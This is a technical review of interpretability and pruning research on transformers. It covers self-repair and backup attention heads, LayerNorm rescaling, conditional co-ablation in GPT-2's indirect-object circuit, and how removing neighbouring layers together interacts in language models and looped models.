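In the examples, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention parts hardly changed. Many late MLPs lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less when an attention part that promoted the token was ablated.

In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, ablating an attention part that directly adds 1 logit would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3. The 70% includes both backups and erasers, in proportions that change with depth. The compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLPs that erased less. Those MLPs never supplied the answer, so removing them along with the attention part would not show the effect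 of losing a substitute.

Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 small the year before and suspected that dropout had produced them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards the network for having substitutes. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would also reward robustness.

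### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that part of self-repair does not require a later head or MLP. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They saw self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where the attention part and the MLP run in parallel and nothing except the final normalization follows the head. The normalization, called LayerNorm in these models, divides the stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. A head with a large direct effect often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it shortens the stream. The factor falls to $S'$, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains.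 For a last-layer head with direct effect $\text{DE}$, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A small rescaling can have a large effect because it acts on the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling factor $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

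The type of ablation affects how often removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the norm fell on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

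They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This estimate is rough because the ratio was so noisy that they capped it between 0 and 100% on each token. They treat the average as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a measurement. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if later changes offset 60% of a head's direct effect, including 30% from rescaling, then rescaling accounts for half of the repair.

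The rest of the self-repair comes from later heads and MLPs, and often from a few neurons that erase less once the head is ablated. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the second-to-last layer of Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer's MLP offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A researcher therefore can't find one fixed set of repairing neurons and remove it together with the head.

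Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain genuine backups by suggesting that several heads can do the same job. The first head to detect that the job has not been done does it and outputs a signal that it is done, so later heads do not repeat it. As this predicts, the direct effect of one head in GPT-2 medium fell when they added three times the head's own output to its input. But they did not notice any repair of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token, so the explanation can't cover every head.

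### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied backups are in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses on the sentences about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Three heads, the name movers (L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0), copy the right name, and the eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. Two more heads, the negative name movers (L10H7 and L11H10), promote the wrong name. The other 13 of the circuit's 26 heads detect the repeated name and steer the later heads away from it.

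In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups contribute. They zero-ablated groups of heads and recorded how much the logit difference between the two names fell. They call this difference the margin, and it was 2.57 on their sentences before any heads were ablated.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
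| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name movers or the backups alone does little damage. Removing both groups does nearly twice the damage expected from the single effects, while the effects of a random set of the same size roughly add up. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when they are gone. About half of the margin remains with both groups removed, so these eleven heads are not the model's only route to the answer.

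The name movers directly added 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only about a ninth of that amount. After the removal, the direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11, and the combined direct effect of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, an increase of 1.16. The documented backups therefore supplied only about half of the compensation from heads.

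Much of the other half probably comes from L10H7, a negative name mover. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that replacing its output with its output from a sentence with different names raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. The head behaves as if it has nothing left to suppress, and it even begins to help slightly. Gong and colleagues also repeatedly found L10H7 among the eight heads whose direct effect on the margin rose most.

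### Searching for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backup heads once the primary heads, here the name movers, are known. They remove each remaining head from the intact model and, separately, from the model without the primary heads, then check how much larger its effect is in the second case.

To measure the size of an effect, let $v_i$ be the change that a removal causes in the logit of token $i$, and let $p_i$ be the token's probability in the intact model. The size is the variance of the changes, weighted by these probabilities and averaged over prompts:

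$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and a removal lowers one logit by 2, the size is 1. If it lowers both by 2, the size is 0, because the probabilities stay the same. With $z_M$ for the logits after removing a set $M$, and $S$ for the primary heads, the score of head $u$ is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

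A head that matters equally in both models scores 0, however important it is. A positive score means that the head's effect grew, but the head may help or hurt, because the variance ignores the direction of the effect.

The Möbius transform implies that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of the interaction terms that link it to the primary heads. With three primary heads, there are seven such terms: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The method measures the sum without computing each term separately. It needs 283 runs over the prompts for the 141 candidate heads, while measuring just the pairs would take 567.

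The reason for removing the primary heads at all is that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like a useless head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. Head $b$ is a backup with activation $a_b$, head $n$ is useless with activation $a_n$, and both activations are 1. The logits are

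$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the direction of the right answer. With $q = 1$, the bracket is 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and neither does removing $n$, which does not appear in the formula. The derivative of the output with respect to each activation is also 0. The two heads therefore have the same activation, the same derivative and the same single effect, so any score based on these three quantities must rate them equally. With $q = 0$, the bracket becomes $a_b$, and removing $b$ loses the whole answer.

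The proof covers only scores that use those three quantities for one head at a time. Other information from the intact model can still identify a backup. Gong and colleagues found that measuring how strongly a head attends to the indirect object's name identified the eight backups very well, but choosing this test requires knowing what the backups do.

### Recovery and freezing

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads and checked where the eight documented backups fell. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

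| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Comparing the two models is more informative than looking at either one alone. Taking the same difference with the gradient-based score raised its AUC to 0.938, so most of the gain comes from the comparison and little from how size is measured.

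Despite an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups ranked among the top eight heads, so removing those heads would miss the other four. About six ranked among the top 20.

The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their effects after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a separate list without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the indirect object and tend to copy names, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation identified the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

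The growth of the backups depends on which heads are removed, and a general disturbance doesn't explain it. As a matched control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change in output. On new prompts, these control sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Rescaling doesn't explain the growth either. When they held the normalization factors at their intact values, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

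To test directly whether the backups repair the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their intact outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing keeps the backups' usual contribution and blocks only their response to the removal, so this loss is direct evidence of active repair. Removing the backups after the name movers lowers the margin by a further 1.02. Roughly 0.57 of that comes from losing their response and 0.45 from losing what they were already writing before the name movers were removed.

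Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation produced a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets, though the random sets varied widely. A large loss doesn't prove that a method found the right heads, because the top eight from the gradient-based score included none of the documented backups, yet freezing them produced a loss of 1.36. Many heads evidently respond when the name movers are removed.

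### The dispute over the eight backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's effect on the margin before and after removing the three name movers. They replaced outputs with those from a sentence with the same template but new names.

| Backup head | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 * | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 * | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
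| L9H0 * | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 * | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

The asterisks mark the four heads that Wang and colleagues described as behaving like name movers. Three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, although they are the heads one would most expect to take over. The largest change is in L11H2, which harms the answer in the intact model and helps it once the name movers are removed.

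This seems to contradict the high AUC, though the different replacement values may partly explain the discrepancy. When the name movers' outputs come from a sentence with other names, they probably still carry a copied name, though the wrong one. A backup that responds to the absence of any copied name might then stay inactive, whereas zero ablation would activate it. This can't fully explain the discrepancy, because L10H2 and L11H2 respond strongly under the same replacement.

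Gong and colleagues checked whether their ranking depends on the replacement. The AUC was 0.941 with zeros, 0.974 with means, 0.961 with resampled outputs and 0.963 with random noise of matching mean and spread. This makes the replacement a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because their means and resampled outputs came from ordinary Mary and John sentences, which repeat one name, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used sentences without a repeated name.

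The output measure may explain more. Conditional co-ablation measures the change in the whole distribution over tokens, and less than 1% of each backup's effect on that distribution lies along the difference between the two names. L10H10's effect on the whole output could therefore grow while its effect on the margin stays the same. AUC also depends only on rank. The average growth of the other heads was close to zero, so a backup can rank above most of them with a small increase.

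When both studies use the margin, they agree that removing a backup has a larger average effect when the name movers are absent. Gong and colleagues report that removing one backup lowers the margin by 0.046 on average with the name movers present and by 0.102 without them. The averages from the table above are 0.056 and 0.19, an even larger increase. The studies also roughly agree on L10H6, whose direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The group as a whole clearly compensates, but which of its members do so is still an open question.

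The label "backup" causes part of the confusion. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the eight heads were those outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed. That rule selects heads with a large effect after the removal, whether or not it was smaller before. L10H10 and L10H1 may be weaker name movers that always work alongside the main three. Rushing and Nanda found that, on other text, the so-called backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. Settling the question would require measuring how much each head's effect on the margin changes under both kinds of replacement.

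### Other circuits and models

Conditional co-ablation has a less clear advantage outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with the results of freezing tests for four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, each on three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation between the two was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed four induction heads together with the method's ten best candidates for backups. In every model, this did more damage than removing the induction heads with ten random heads. But in three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, removing candidates chosen by single ablation did even more damage.

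MLPs can also compensate for one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences that give the year an event began and leave the model to complete the year it ended. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered their measure of the right answer by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together also lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating the layer 0 MLP together with any one of the next three lowered it by less than the sum, as we would expect if those three build on layer 0's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not freeze any MLPs, so the larger-than-sum effects could reflect either repair or duplication.

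The same question arises for factual recall, where the Hydra effect was studied. An intact model could recall a fact by several paths at once, so blocking one may do little damage even if no other path changes. Self-repair occurs only if another path grows stronger when one is blocked.

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (*Is One Layer Enough?*, 2026) tried to distinguish repair from redundancy for whole layers in six transformers that make predictions from tables. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn the stream at that point into a prediction. They then skipped one layer and measured prediction quality at every later layer. Quality should not drop at all if the skipped layer was redundant, whereas a drop followed by a recovery means that later layers made up for the loss.

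They found such recoveries after skipping middle and late layers, most clearly in TabPFNv2. The models did not recover from losing the first layer. The recoveries help explain why removing a middle layer can leave the final output almost unchanged even though the layer does useful work.

But a network can recover from a skipped layer without any later layer changing the rule it applies. Suppose every layer removes half of the remaining error. Skipping one leaves twice the usual error at the next layer, and the following layers keep halving it until the difference is too small to notice. Balef and colleagues' final experiment shows that this kind of repetition is possible. They trained a small tabular model with six layers and another that applied a single layer up to six times, and the two performed almost equally well. In a network like the second, skipping one step is close to stopping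 one step early, and the later steps can make up for it without any dedicated backup.

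## Removing neighbouring layers one at a time and together

If every layer of a network halves the remaining error, skipping one layer doubles the final error and skipping two quadruples it. If the intact network's error is 1, removing either layer alone adds 1 and removing both adds 3, which is more than the sum of the separate increases. The excess is the same however far apart the two layers are. In ordinary language models, removing two layers together also tends to do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, but mainly when the layers are close together. In a model that runs some of its layers twice, skipping neighbouring repetitions together does less damage than the sum of skipping each alone.

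### Every combination of a few groups

There are about 226 million ways to remove 12 layers from a 32-layer model. Su and colleagues made an exhaustive search possible by grouping adjacent layers in pairs, which leaves 16 groups and only 8,008 ways to remove six of them. They evaluated every set of up to six groups in three models and up to four groups in a fourth. They also evaluated every set of up to three single layers in Qwen3-1.7B, where the pattern was the same. In total, they evaluated about 53,000 sets.

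| Model | Layers | Groups | Most groups removed | Average gap from the additive prediction, from two groups to the most | Critical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 14 | 6 | 21% to 50% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17 | 6 | 15% to 31% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 6 | 7% to 25% | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 20 | 4 | 11% to 22% | 3 |

The gap, as a share of the average damage, grows in every model as more groups are removed, but it combines two opposite kinds of interaction.

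A group is critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity (a loss increase of more than 0.69 nats). Most critical groups are at the start of the network. Removing two of them together raises the loss much less than the sum of their separate increases, because the loss levels off once the model has failed. Suppose removing either group raises the loss from 3 to 10 nats. Adding the two increases predicts a loss of 17 nats when both are removed, but a model that gave 128,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of only 11.8. The negative interaction term therefore does not show that the two groups work together.

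These terms can cause large errors in a method that considers only single layers and pairs. Suppose removing one critical group does 7 nats of damage and removing any larger number does 8. Each pair term is then 8 − 14 = −6. For four critical groups, the method adds the four single effects (28) and the six pair terms (−36) to get −8, so it predicts that removing all four would improve the model. The sets that Su and colleagues chose with such a method were 189 to 226,000 times worse than the best set.

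Among the other groups, the average pair term is positive and shrinks as the distance between the groups grows. An exponential curve fits the decline over the first four distances, with a decay length of 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. Beyond about 10 layers, the terms are close to zero. Pair terms account for 52 to 76% of the non-additivity when three groups are removed, and interactions among larger sets of nearby groups matter more as more groups are removed.

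Smaller experiments give similar results. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, and that removing all three raised it by 22.3%. The separate increases sum to 17.0%, but effects that add in loss multiply in perplexity, so the expected increase without any interaction is 18.0%. For layers 5 and 15 alone, which are ten layers apart, the same calculation gives 10.8%, and the measured increase was 11.8%. Most of the interaction therefore appeared only when layer 13, a near neighbour of 15, was also removed.

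*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that, of 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B, 21 could each be removed alone with perplexity rising by less than 0.5. Removing four layers chosen by the paper's ranking gave a perplexity of 7.9, and removing eight gave 14.6. Going from four to eight therefore added 6.7, whereas four single-layer increases of less than 0.5 would add up to less than 2.

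### Why a single block does badly

A block of consecutive layers contains as many close pairs as possible. With Gemma's decay length, the pair term halves for each additional two-layer group of distance between the pair. If the term is 0.4 nats for adjacent groups, the 15 pairs in a block of six groups add 3.2 nats of damage. Two distant runs of three groups contain six close pairs, which add 2.0 nats. If the single effects were equal, this difference of 1.2 nats would make the perplexity after removing the block about 3.4 times as high as after removing the two runs.

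The measured differences are of this order. The table gives the perplexity of the best single block as an excess over the best set of any shape:

| Model | 3 groups removed | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

With four or more groups removed, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs. Su and colleagues call a single block "close to the worst choice", but the table compares the block only with the best set, and sets that include several critical groups are presumably worse than the block. It is safer to conclude that a method restricted to single blocks will choose a much worse set than the best one.

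"Best" here means best on 16 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. On 16 other passages, the same set was best in 13 of 17 settings. With 64 passages, the agreement rose to 100% in the two models checked, so the disagreements were sampling noise. Such noise can change which of two similar sets is best, but it is unlikely to produce gaps of several hundred percent.

### Tests of possible causes

One possible cause of the interaction is that later layers receive a stream unlike anything in training. A layer may add nearly the same vector to the stream on every text, and removing two neighbours takes away two such vectors. To test this, Su and colleagues replaced each removed group's output with its average. The pair term for neighbours rose from 0.38 with plain removal to 0.55. They conclude that the interaction comes from lost computation. The test rules out the missing constant vectors as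 the cause, but a stream containing averaged outputs is also unusual, so other effects of unfamiliar input remain possible.

Differences in how much later layers compensated did not explain which pairs interacted strongly either, because the amount of compensation correlated only weakly with the pair terms. Later layers may still compensate for part of every removal.

The curvature of the loss function could also produce an excess. Suppose only two answers are possible, the logit difference is 3.56, and each of two removals lowers it by 2. The loss rises by 0.16 nats after one removal and by 0.91 after both, although the effects on the logits add exactly. Su and colleagues calculated how much of each pair term came from curvature. For distant pairs, curvature still contributed 0.24, even though the total interaction was about zero. Curvature therefore can't explain why the interaction fades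 with distance, though it may contribute to the excess for close pairs.

They also checked whether the effects add up in the logits and stop adding up only in the loss. When the layers were removed together, the change in the logits differed by 50 to 70% from the sum of the changes when each was removed alone, which means that much of the interaction arises inside the network.

The only explanation with some support is that nearby groups of layers compute similar functions, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other. Su and colleagues measured similarity with linear CKA, which is high when texts that produce similar outputs in one group also do so in the other, and tested whether it predicted the pair term among groups the same distance apart. The partial rank correlation was 0.37 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.36 in Llama, but it was not significant in Qwen3-14B (0.11) or Gemma (−0.06).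 Similar functions may therefore be part of the explanation in two of the four models, but why the interaction is local in all four remains unexplained.

### Replacing a run with a linear map

Engineers can repair a shortened model without retraining it. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, replace a run of removed layers with one matrix $T$. They run the intact model on some text and record three vectors at each token. These are the MLP output $m$ of the last layer before the run, the stream $y$ just before that layer adds $m$, and the stream $h$ after the run. They then choose $T$ so that

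$$y + mT \approx h$$

as closely as possible across all tokens. In the version that Su and colleagues use, closeness means the smallest total squared error, with a small penalty on large entries in $T$. The kept layer's MLP ends with a matrix multiplication, so $T$ can usually be merged into its weights. The repaired model is then exactly as large and as fast as the unrepaired one.

A toy case shows how a repair fitted after removal can eliminate an interaction. The stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of two layers doubles it, so the intact output is 4. Removing one layer gives 2, a squared error of 4. Removing both gives 1, a squared error of 9, which exceeds the two single-layer errors' sum of 8. A repair that multiplies by 2 after a single removal, or by 4 after both, brings every error to zero, so the interaction disappears. The fit uses the combined effect of all the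 removed layers, so it doesn't matter how they depended on one another.

Real layers are not linear, and the repair removes only part of the interaction. With the most groups removed, the average gap from the additive prediction fell from 62% to 36% in Qwen3-1.7B, from 66% to 52% in Gemma, from 57% to 28% in Llama and from 25% to 15% in Qwen3-14B. (The starting values are higher than in the first table, apparently because they leave out sets with critical groups.)

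Separate runs of removed layers still interact after repair, because each repair map is fitted to the intact network and removing an earlier run changes the input to the later map. The sum of the repaired runs' separate effects explained 80 to 90% of the variation in damage when two runs were removed, but at most 44% when six were.

A repaired model therefore favours fewer, longer runs. The best repaired set was one block, or one block and a second run. The best single block was the overall optimum in 9 of 18 settings and within 5% of it in 13. The table gives perplexities at the heaviest pruning tested:

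| Model | Groups removed | Intact | Best set under repair | Block chosen by ReplaceMe | Best set without repair | The same set, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 99.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 32.0 | 51.9 | 149.8 | 93.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 13.7 | 35.1 | 94.0 | 84.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 21.3 | 23.1 | 25.6 |

In Qwen3-14B the repair made the best unrepaired set worse, from 23.1 to 25.6. The map minimizes the error in the stream, but a smaller error can still do more harm if it lies in a direction that affects later layers more. Even with the best repaired sets, the models are clearly damaged, and Llama's perplexity is more than twice that of the intact model.

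ReplaceMe removes the block of layers whose input and output are most similar in direction. Shopkhoev and colleagues report that an exhaustive search confirmed that this choice is optimal or nearly optimal. Su and colleagues found that its perplexity was 11 to 189% higher than that of the best repaired set. Both claims are partly true when 8 of Llama's 32 layers are removed. ReplaceMe's block was among the most accurate on question-answering tasks, but its perplexity was 79% higher than that of a set chosen with the repair in place.

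A score that takes account of the later layers ranks blocks much better. Let $\delta_t$ be the error that remains in the stream at token $t$ after the repair, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream there. Su and colleagues score a block as

$$\sum_t (g_t \cdot \delta_t)^2.$$

An error counts only to the extent that it lies in a direction that changes the loss. The block with the lowest score was within 5% of the best block at 19 of 22 block lengths, while the block chosen by cosine distance was that close at only 2. Both scores can be computed from the intact model alone.

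### The best layers for one measure can be the worst for another

All of these optima are for the loss on Wikipedia text. The ranking can reverse on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, as in the earlier example from Llama. Qwen3-14B shows the same reversal with 10 of its 40 layers removed. It scored 24.7%, no better than guessing, without the set chosen on Wikipedia text, and 68.4% without a set of deep layers chosen by cosine similarity. The intact model scored 80.8%.

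The difference comes from the middle layers. They have the smallest effect on the loss on Wikipedia text, so a search on that text removes them, but MMLU accuracy depends on them. The damaged models still followed the format of the test but had apparently lost the ability to find the right answer. They put 80 to 93% of their probability on the four answer letters, and none gave the same letter to more than 56% of the questions. Qwen3-14B with ReplaceMe's block also scored near chance, but for a different reason. It put only 6% of its probability on the letters and answered "A" to 80% of the questions.

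When Su and colleagues searched with MMLU questions instead, they found a set of 10 layers whose removal left Qwen3-14B at 75.1%. This was an improvement, but sets chosen this way had 1.7 to 4.9 times the perplexity of those chosen on Wikipedia text. *SliMOO* (2026) also finds that layers' contributions differ markedly between tasks, and it searches for sets that balance several tasks. It is unknown whether the local super-additivity holds for MMLU accuracy, because the decomposition into interaction terms used only the loss.

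### Layers that run twice

The opposite pattern appears in Accordion, a 24-layer language model that can run up to 12 of its layers twice. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, built it so that users can choose how much computation to use. At the highest setting, each of layers 7 to 18 runs, then immediately runs again on its own output with the same weights. Learned factors, called gates, scale what the second run writes. Lower settings repeat only the first nine, six or three of these layers, or none. Each training batch used one of the five settings, chosen at random.

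To measure a single effect, Zhang and colleagues started from the highest setting, deleted what one layer wrote in its second run and let everything after it recompute. They then did the same for three layers at once. The table gives the increase in loss in thousandths of a nat per token:

| Layers whose repetition was removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect as a share of the sum |
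|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

The effects are strongly sub-additive for the adjacent sets and almost exactly additive for the spaced ones. Deleting all twelve repetitions made the model worse by 13.38, which is a quarter of the summed single effects and less than the effect of deleting only those in layers 7, 11 and 15. Once those three are gone, deleting the other nine improves the model. Much of a single-layer score in Accordion therefore measures the harm of leaving one repetition out while its neighbours still run, so the score does not measure what the repetition adds to a model without it.

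Training explains some of these results, because deleting the last three repetitions, or all twelve, leaves a setting that the model was trained on. But deleting only the repetitions in layers 7 to 9 leaves a sequence that never occurred in training, and the joint effect was still only a third of the sum.

The pairs show that removing adjacent layers does not always have a joint effect well below the sum of their single-layer effects. The joint effect was 47% of the sum for layers 10 and 11 but 97% for layers 9 and 10. For layers 9 and 11, it was 114%. At layers 7, 8, 10 and 11, the second run's output points partly against the output of the next layer's first run. The three tested adjacent pairs that begin with one of these layers had joint effects of 47 to 77% of the sum, compared with 87% and 97% for the other two adjacent pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a link, and Zhang and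 colleagues point out that opposing directions in the intact model do not demonstrate compensation. They would have to measure how the next layer responds to the deletion. The triplets do not isolate the effect of distance either, because the adjacent and spaced sets contain different layers.

### What each experiment removed

The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments removed different things:

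| | Su and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What was removed | Whole layers, in groups of two | Only the second run of a layer |
| What remained of the layer | Nothing | Its first run, with the same weights |
| Removal during training | Not part of the experiment | Part of four of the five settings |
| Size of the effects | Tenths of a nat or more | Thousandths of a nat |
| Close neighbours | More damage than the sum | Usually less than the sum |
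| Distant layers | Roughly additive | Roughly additive |

Saturation can't explain Accordion's sub-additive effects, although it does explain those of critical groups. Deleting all twelve repetitions raises the loss by only 0.013 nats, so the model is still far from failure.

One hypothesis is that each layer in an ordinary model does work that only its neighbours can partly cover, so removing the neighbours too leaves none of that work covered. In Accordion, the first run of each layer remains and, on this account, does the essential work. The second runs are corrections that neighbouring layers have adapted to, so deleting one creates a mismatch and deleting several together removes it. Neither experiment tests this explanation. A direct test would be to delete both runs of layers in Accordion, one layer at a time and then neighbouring layers together. If the damage from removing whole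 layers is super-additive there too, the difference comes from what was removed rather than from the model.

*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) provides some indirect support. Kolokolov trained small models that repeat a block of layers. When some training steps ran the block only once, the gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5 and each extra pass became a small correction. When every step ran it at least twice, the gates stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 and each pass kept the strength of a full layer. Accordion's training included steps without repetition, and its average gates range from 0.36 to 0.69 in layers 7 to 12 and from 0.06 to 0.11 in layers 16 to 18, so its early gates are larger than Kolokolov's corrections would suggest. The hypothesis predicts weaker sub-additivity in a model trained always to repeat its layers, but nobody has yet reported that comparison.

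### Does searching over sets help?

The simplest way to choose $n$ layers to remove is one-shot selection, which measures the effect of removing each layer alone and then removes the $n$ layers with the smallest effects. Greedy selection removes the layer with the smallest effect, retests the remaining layers in the shortened model, and repeats. It accounts for interactions with layers already removed, but it can't put a layer back.

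Without repair, greedy selection found the exact optimum in 13 of the 20 settings that Su and colleagues could check. One-shot selection did much worse, and when it removed four groups, perplexity was 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma. The groups with the smallest single effects tend to be close together, so one-shot selection removes a nearly unbroken block.

*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* reaches a different conclusion: more complex searches gain little over one-shot selection, and the choice of text and objective matters more. It compares seven methods on three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table gives perplexities on web text, the kind of text that the methods used to choose layers:

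| Model | 7 removed, one-shot | 7 removed, best method | 9 removed, one-shot | 9 removed, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 16.71 | 16.70 | 23.25 | 21.98 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 16.72 | 16.58 | 22.71 | 21.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.20 | 19.83 | 29.51 | 23.62 |

In the LLaMA models, one-shot selection is at most 7% worse than the best alternative. In Qwen3 it is 12% and 25% worse, which is hard to call marginal. These gaps may understate the real ones, because the best of the seven methods may not have found the best possible set. Two of the searches started from the single-layer scores, which could have kept them close to the one-shot choice. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* acknowledges this possible bias and its use of a single random seed, but argues that the methods moved far enough from their starting point to make such a bias unlikely.

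A better result on the search text may not carry over to other text. With nine layers removed from LLaMA3.1, greedy selection gave lower perplexity than one-shot selection on web text (21.71 against 22.71) but much higher perplexity on passages from novels (93.28 against 41.02). A longer search also did not always give higher accuracy. With seven layers removed from LLaMA3 using a task-based objective, one-shot selection reached 58.0% accuracy in about nine minutes, greedy selection reached 60.7% in 54 minutes, and a broader search reached 60.1% in almost four hours.

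Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models tested and the amount of pruning. The 581% gap comes from Gemma, which *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* did not test. Ding and colleagues found that re-scoring after each removal helped little when they removed three layers from LLaMA-2-7B, but a great deal when they removed twelve. Repair also changes the comparison. Su and colleagues applied the same repair to every chosen set in eight settings. Compared with greedy selection under repair, perplexity was on average 21% higher with one-shot selection under repair and 19% higher with greedy selection that ignored the repair until the end. A more thorough search therefore gains little if it evaluates models without the repair they will later receive.

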